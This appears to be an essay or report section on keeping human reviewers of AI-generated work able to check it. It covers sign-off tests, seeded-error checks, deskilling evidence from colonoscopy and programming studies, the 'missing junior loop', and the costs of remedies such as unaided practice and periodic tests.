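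The main objection to testing oversight is cost. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight scheme for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would require this for all high-risk systems. The results would also go out of date whenever the system or the workload changed. Still, most companies can afford a seeded-error test with 40 errors for their few most important uses. For low-stakes uses such as stationery orders, a company can skip both the test and the review, as long as it doesn't describe the orders as checked.

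Dividing responsibility according to what each person controls would address Elish's argument better than relieving reviewers of all of it. The reviewer would be responsible for the checks they recorded, and the manager who set the volume and hours would be responsible for whether those checks were possible. Removing all responsibility from reviewers would be a mistake, since people who feel accountable seem to check more.

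### A test for a sign-off

An organisation can ask five questions about any signature that is supposed to show that someone reviewed a document:

1. **Was there enough time?** Compare the hours the reviewer actually had with the hours that a proper check took in a timed trial.
2. **Is the reviewer competent?** The reviewer should be able to find planted errors of the kind that matter in this work, without help from the AI system that produced it.
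3. **Could the reviewer see the evidence?** They need the contracts, tables and other sources themselves, and should not have to rely on the AI system's summary of them.
4. **Was the reviewer free to reject it?** Look for a case in which someone rejected work that a senior manager wanted, and find out what happened to the work and to the reviewer. If a rejection means that the reviewer has to rewrite the document over the weekend, they are not really free.
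5. **Is there a record of rejections?** It should give the reason for each one and state whether anyone overruled it.

A record with no rejections can also indicate a problem. If 5% of briefings are wrong and a reviewer finds 65% of the wrong ones, the reviewer should reject about three in every 100, and the chance of rejecting none in 100 is under 4%. A reviewer who has rejected none after 100 briefings may be checking unusually good work, but a seeded-error test would be worthwhile.

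If a proper check takes an hour, the manager with 24 briefings and two hours doesn't have time to check them all. The company could give the manager fewer briefings or pass some to another reviewer. If it does neither, it should log the briefings as unchecked and let the manager sign only for the decision to use them anyway.

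## Keeping staff able to check

A reviewer who passes a seeded-error test this year may fail it in five years if an AI system has done all the analysis in between. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over if it failed. Automation had taken away the daily work through which operators learned to handle failures, which demand more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

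Bainbridge pointed out that people recall most easily what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A reviewer who meets one serious error every five weeks also gets little practice.

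In the purchasing department, the three specialists who know the tariffs may stop looking them up and become slower to notice a wrong one. Recruits may never learn the tariffs, because the AI system has always supplied them. The department as a whole may also forget how to do the work. If the specialist who decided to add 4% to one supplier's prices to cover breakages retires, the AI system could keep adding it for years without anyone knowing why.

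Experienced staff can hide these losses for a while. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time still relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes an accounting firm that lost its understanding of work it had automated. Because the study covers one firm, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

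### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

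The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in all four clinics, though by very different amounts.

The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a seasonal effect or some other change at the clinics could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

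Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead, which seems more likely. Other research has found that people's eyes move less across the screen when software marks growths for them, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark might search less on days without one. The result is the same for the patient, but a habit should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

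A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
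| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but almost none of that gain remained after the software was removed, when the analysis accounted for which doctors did the colonoscopies in each phase.

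Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off. The Norwegian trial also did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change. Perhaps the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths that the Norwegian trial would have left out.

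The Norwegian result also does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, it is consistent with a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over nearly two years could have hidden a loss. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, so an organisation should treat deskilling as a risk and measure it in its own staff.

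### What beginners learn when AI helps

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library (a set of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

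According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the difference as 17%, but the 4.15 points it reports, out of 27, come to about 15%.) The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer most needs.

The programmers without AI probably learned more about errors because they ran into more of them. The typical programmer in that group encountered three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical programmer with AI encountered one.

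How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

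The trial lasted about an hour, and participants earned a flat fee and had no need to remember the library afterwards. It therefore shows that people can use AI to finish a task without learning how the library works, but it doesn't show what happens to a junior analyst over three years. Losses could be larger with today's AI agents, which leave the user less to do than a chat assistant did.

Longer studies have found that using AI can lower or raise people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students in which ordinary access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and those students did about as well in the exam as students who had never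 used AI. In another trial with 211 people, access to an assistant improved later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked it for explanations.

Performance with AI is a poor guide to what someone has learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and some asked for AI help in the middle phase. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the difference does not prove that AI caused it. People's results while using AI consistently overstated what they could do afterwards. A manager who judges recruits by their AI-assisted briefings would likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

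### When nobody trains the next reviewers

Juniors have usually trained by doing routine work that their organisation needs. A recruit who drafts 200 supplier briefings is useful to the department and also learns to spot wrong prices. If an AI system writes the briefings, the department may not hire the recruit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "missing junior loop". Automating entry-level work removes the experience that turns juniors into experts, so the number of people able to verify AI output shrinks just as the organisation needs more of them.

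The damage from ending junior hiring takes years to appear. Suppose a company has 12 competent reviewers. Two leave each year, and two juniors qualify each year after five years' training. If the company stops hiring juniors, those already in training will keep the number of reviewers at 12 for five years. It will then fall to ten in the sixth year and eight in the seventh. If the company resumes hiring at the end of the sixth year, the first two new reviewers will qualify at the end of the eleventh, when they will be the only reviewers it has.

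No single company has a strong reason to prevent this. A company that pays for five years of training can lose the new expert to a rival that trained nobody and offers a higher salary. Organisations have a similar incentive to leave work unchecked, because they save money while others bear part of the loss.

Hiring data fit the beginning of this argument. Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. The later steps of the missing junior loop remain a prediction, because nobody can tell from hiring figures how many experts there will be in ten years. A firm might hire half as many juniors and train them better, or people might learn the work elsewhere.

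Juniors who do get hired may also practise differently from their predecessors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how people practise competitive programming that was consistent with AI use. The shift came from newer cohorts rather than from established users changing how they practised. The data cannot show that AI caused it, but they suggest that managers should look at beginners separately from experienced staff.

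The economists who described the missing junior loop acknowledge that AI can also speed up training. They expect "synthetic practice" on simulated cases generated by AI to shorten the time people take to master a skill. A junior buyer might see only six disputed contracts in a year of ordinary work but could practise on 60 simulated ones in a month.

Some evidence supports this. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large gain. The people did the work and the AI commented on it, which is the reverse of asking AI for a draft and reading it.

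Doctors who trained with AI have also done well without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined six newly trained doctors' first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each. The three who had trained with software that marked growths found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The software's frequent alerts may have taught the first group to look more slowly and thoroughly.

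With three doctors in each group, however, one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference. Having 6,000 patients makes the averages precise but doesn't rule this out, because the trainees weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

Simulated practice is limited because, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. A junior who practises on sixty contract disputes invented by an AI system will learn the kinds of dispute that the system can already generate. The exercises may also leave out the errors that the system misses in its own briefings, so experts should add real mistakes from the organisation's records.

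### Which skills an organisation can let go

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few accountants can still add a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors could, and a firm would waste money trying to preserve that skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, apply this reasoning to the Polish study. They use the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth.

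On this view, a fall in unaided performance matters only when the tool is missing or wrong. In pooled trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the software is always available, patients could be better off even if their doctors would do worse without it.

Some of that gain may not be real, however. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori pointed out in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues that doctors in such trials often work both with and without AI. If using AI makes them worse when they work without it, the comparison exaggerates its benefit. At the extreme, if AI caused the entire six-point fall in the Polish study and the same fall occurred in the trials, the 8.1-point gain would shrink to about two points. Budzyń and colleagues describe the Polish study as hypothesis-generating in the same reply, so the two-point figure is not an estimate.

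The comparison with earlier tools also has a weakness. People who used calculators for arithmetic still had to decide what to calculate. Fan argues that learners can now delegate the higher-level thinking as well, citing an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant in which students most often delegated creating and analysing.

A reasonable criterion is to keep the skills that people need to notice that an output is wrong. An accountant with a calculator can forget long division but must still see that 10% of €80 million cannot be €80 million. In the purchasing department, this criterion gives the following results:

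| Skill | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing polished prose** | No | A reviewer can find a wrong price without it |
| **Calculating growth rates by hand** | No | A spreadsheet does this reliably |
| **Knowing roughly what a part should cost** | Yes | An outdated price looks normal without it |
| **Reading a contract for ways to leave it** | Yes | Nothing else reveals a clause that the briefing omitted |
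| **Listing the options for a decision** | Yes | A reviewer needs it to notice a missing one |

Some skills seem unnecessary but support a necessary one, which makes it hard to decide whether staff can give them up. Drafting briefings may be one of these, because people may learn what parts cost by drafting them, much as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned about faults by encountering them. A department can test this by planting the same errors for analysts who still draft some briefings and for those who never do. If both groups find equally many, analysts can stop drafting, provided the second group did not learn the work by drafting in earlier years.

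Organisations whose work cannot wait also need staff who can do it when the system is unavailable, for example after a cyberattack. Bainbridge noted that a process can shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. A purchasing department can usually postpone a renewal briefing for two days, but hospital doctors need to be able to make an emergency diagnosis unaided because it cannot be postponed.

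### Remedies and what they cost

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was not feasible, giving them a simulator. The office equivalent is to spend some hours doing analysis without AI. If twelve analysts spend 5% of their time this way, that uses 0.6 of a post. The net loss is smaller if they produce something useful. For example, if they write briefings that take twice as long without AI as with it, the net loss is 0.3 of a post.

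Two hours a week is 5% of a 40-hour week, but 20% of the ten hours that each of the three tariff specialists has for checking. If the hours came out of checking, the department's verification capacity would fall from 30 hours a week to 24, which is just enough for 24 one-hour checks and leaves no slack for a busy week.

Practice without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill. In the months after the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice did not prevent it, possibly because doctors rarely find out when they have missed a growth. An office can give analysts this feedback by having them write recommendations on old contracts without AI, then showing them how each contract turned out.

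The company should also switch the AI off during these sessions instead of asking people not to use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second pilot despite a stricter warning. The participants were online workers hurrying to finish a paid task, but analysts with deadlines face a similar temptation.

Rotation moves people between AI-assisted work and work they do by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it mainly to protect overseers' attention. It could also preserve skills if each analyst spent a month a year on the unusual contracts that the department handles without AI, and it would ensure that several people knew how to do each job. Twelve moves a year, with two days of handover for each, would take 192 hours, or about a tenth of a post.

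Periodic tests without AI show whether skills are fading. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, because a combined figure can hide a loss of skill. Fan describes a learning platform where, after the release of ChatGPT, students' scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Four two-hour tests a year for twelve analysts would take 136 hours, or about 0.08 of a post, including 40 hours to prepare the planted errors. Another reason to keep planted errors out of live work is that, according to Bainbridge, operators stop trusting a system if someone makes it fail more often.

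Juniors can also write their own draft before they see the AI system's version. Comparing the two shows them what they missed and gives them a chance to find what the AI missed. A senior analyst has to join the comparison, since a junior who cannot tell which version is right may learn to copy the AI. Suppose two juniors each spend six hours a week on a draft and a senior spends an hour on each comparison. This takes 14 hours a week, or 0.35 of a post, with only two of those hours coming from senior analysts, whose time is scarcest.

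| Remedy | Share of a post | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided practice** | 0.6 before counting useful output | Detection fell in Poland despite frequent unaided work |
| **Rotation** | About 0.1 | Expert advice |
| **Tests without AI** | About 0.08 | Researchers use such tests to measure skill, not to preserve it |
| **Juniors draft first** | 0.35 | Trials in which people did the work and AI gave hints or feedback |

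The only randomised evidence for any of these remedies comes from the trials of hints and feedback, which tested students and volunteers over short periods rather than office reviewers over years. A department that can afford only one remedy should start with the tests, because they cost the least. If the detection rate without AI holds steady, the department can postpone the more expensive remedies.
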